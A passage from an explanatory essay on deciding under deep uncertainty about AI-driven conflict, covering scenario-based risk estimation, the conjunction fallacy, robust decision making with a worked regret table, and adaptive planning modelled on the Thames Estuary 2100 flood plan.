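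$0.1 billion + ($1,000 billion ÷ 500) = $2.1 billion a year

The estimate is now 21 times as high. Almost all of it comes from an unprecedented event, and it still excludes anything nobody has thought of.

Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that, under certain assumptions, this process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than relying on past events. They think it can also calm exaggerated fears, because a writer who has to explain every step may find that one is implausible. For war, the writer would have to replace Chin's "any event" with a specific one, such as a chip shipment, an intelligence report or damage to a data centre.

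Detail can mislead people too. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The second group gave a higher probability, although the break alone must be at least as likely as the break plus an invasion. A detailed scenario about AI and Taiwan could likewise lead an underwriter to overestimate its probability.

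The mathematical result also can't replace a trial, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method can't remove the deepest uncertainty. The method may work less well for war than for accidents and terrorism, because most property insurance excludes war damage and underwriters therefore have little practice in pricing it.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

A government facing deep uncertainty may not need a probability to make a good decision. Robert Lempert, who worked on RAND's 2024 assessment, helped develop an approach called robust decision making. Analysts test each proposed policy in many possible futures, often thousands, instead of predicting one future and choosing the best policy for it. They look for the conditions in which a policy fails, then change it to fail less badly or less often.

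One way to compare policies is by regret, which is the harm a policy leads to minus the least harm that any available policy would have led to in the same future. Suppose officials in a government disagree, as Fearon and Hendrycks do, about whether a lead in AI would be militarily decisive. The government is considering three policies: racing for the lead, signing a treaty that limits AI but is hard to verify, and setting up an incident channel while making its networks harder to attack. The table gives invented harm scores for each case, with the regret in brackets.

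| Policy | A lead is not decisive | A lead is decisive | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 60 (50) | 20 (0) | 50 |
| Treaty | 10 (0) | 70 (50) | 50 |
| Channel and stronger networks | 20 (10) | 35 (15) | 15 |

The channel and stronger networks come close to the best choice in both futures, though they are not the best in either. A government that wanted to avoid a terrible mistake would choose them without deciding who was right.

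Analysts can also calculate how confident someone would have to be that a lead is decisive to choose a different policy. If *p* is the probability that a lead is decisive, the expected harm is 20 + 15*p* for the channel and stronger networks, 60 − 40*p* for racing and 10 + 60*p* for the treaty. The channel and stronger networks have the lowest expected harm when *p* is between about 22% and 73%, so officials who put *p* at 30% and 70% should still support the same policy.

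The scores in such a table are still guesses, and analysts have to choose which futures and policies to include. Adding a future in which racing causes human extinction would make racing look intolerable, however unlikely that future was. A policy can also change which future happens, because rivals react to it. If one country strengthens its networks, a rival may take this as preparation for an attack.

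The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which protects London from flooding, can be adjusted as sea level changes, so it does not depend on a single forecast. The Environment Agency monitors how fast the water is rising and can bring forward larger works, such as replacing the Thames Barrier, if it rises faster than expected. A government could treat data centres similarly, with stricter clean-power rules that take effect if their emissions pass a set level. That would work in any of the IEA's scenarios, because officials can measure electricity use and have years to respond. They cannot measure the danger of war in the same way, and a crisis may give them only hours, so measures such as an incident channel have to be in place before anyone knows whether they will be needed.
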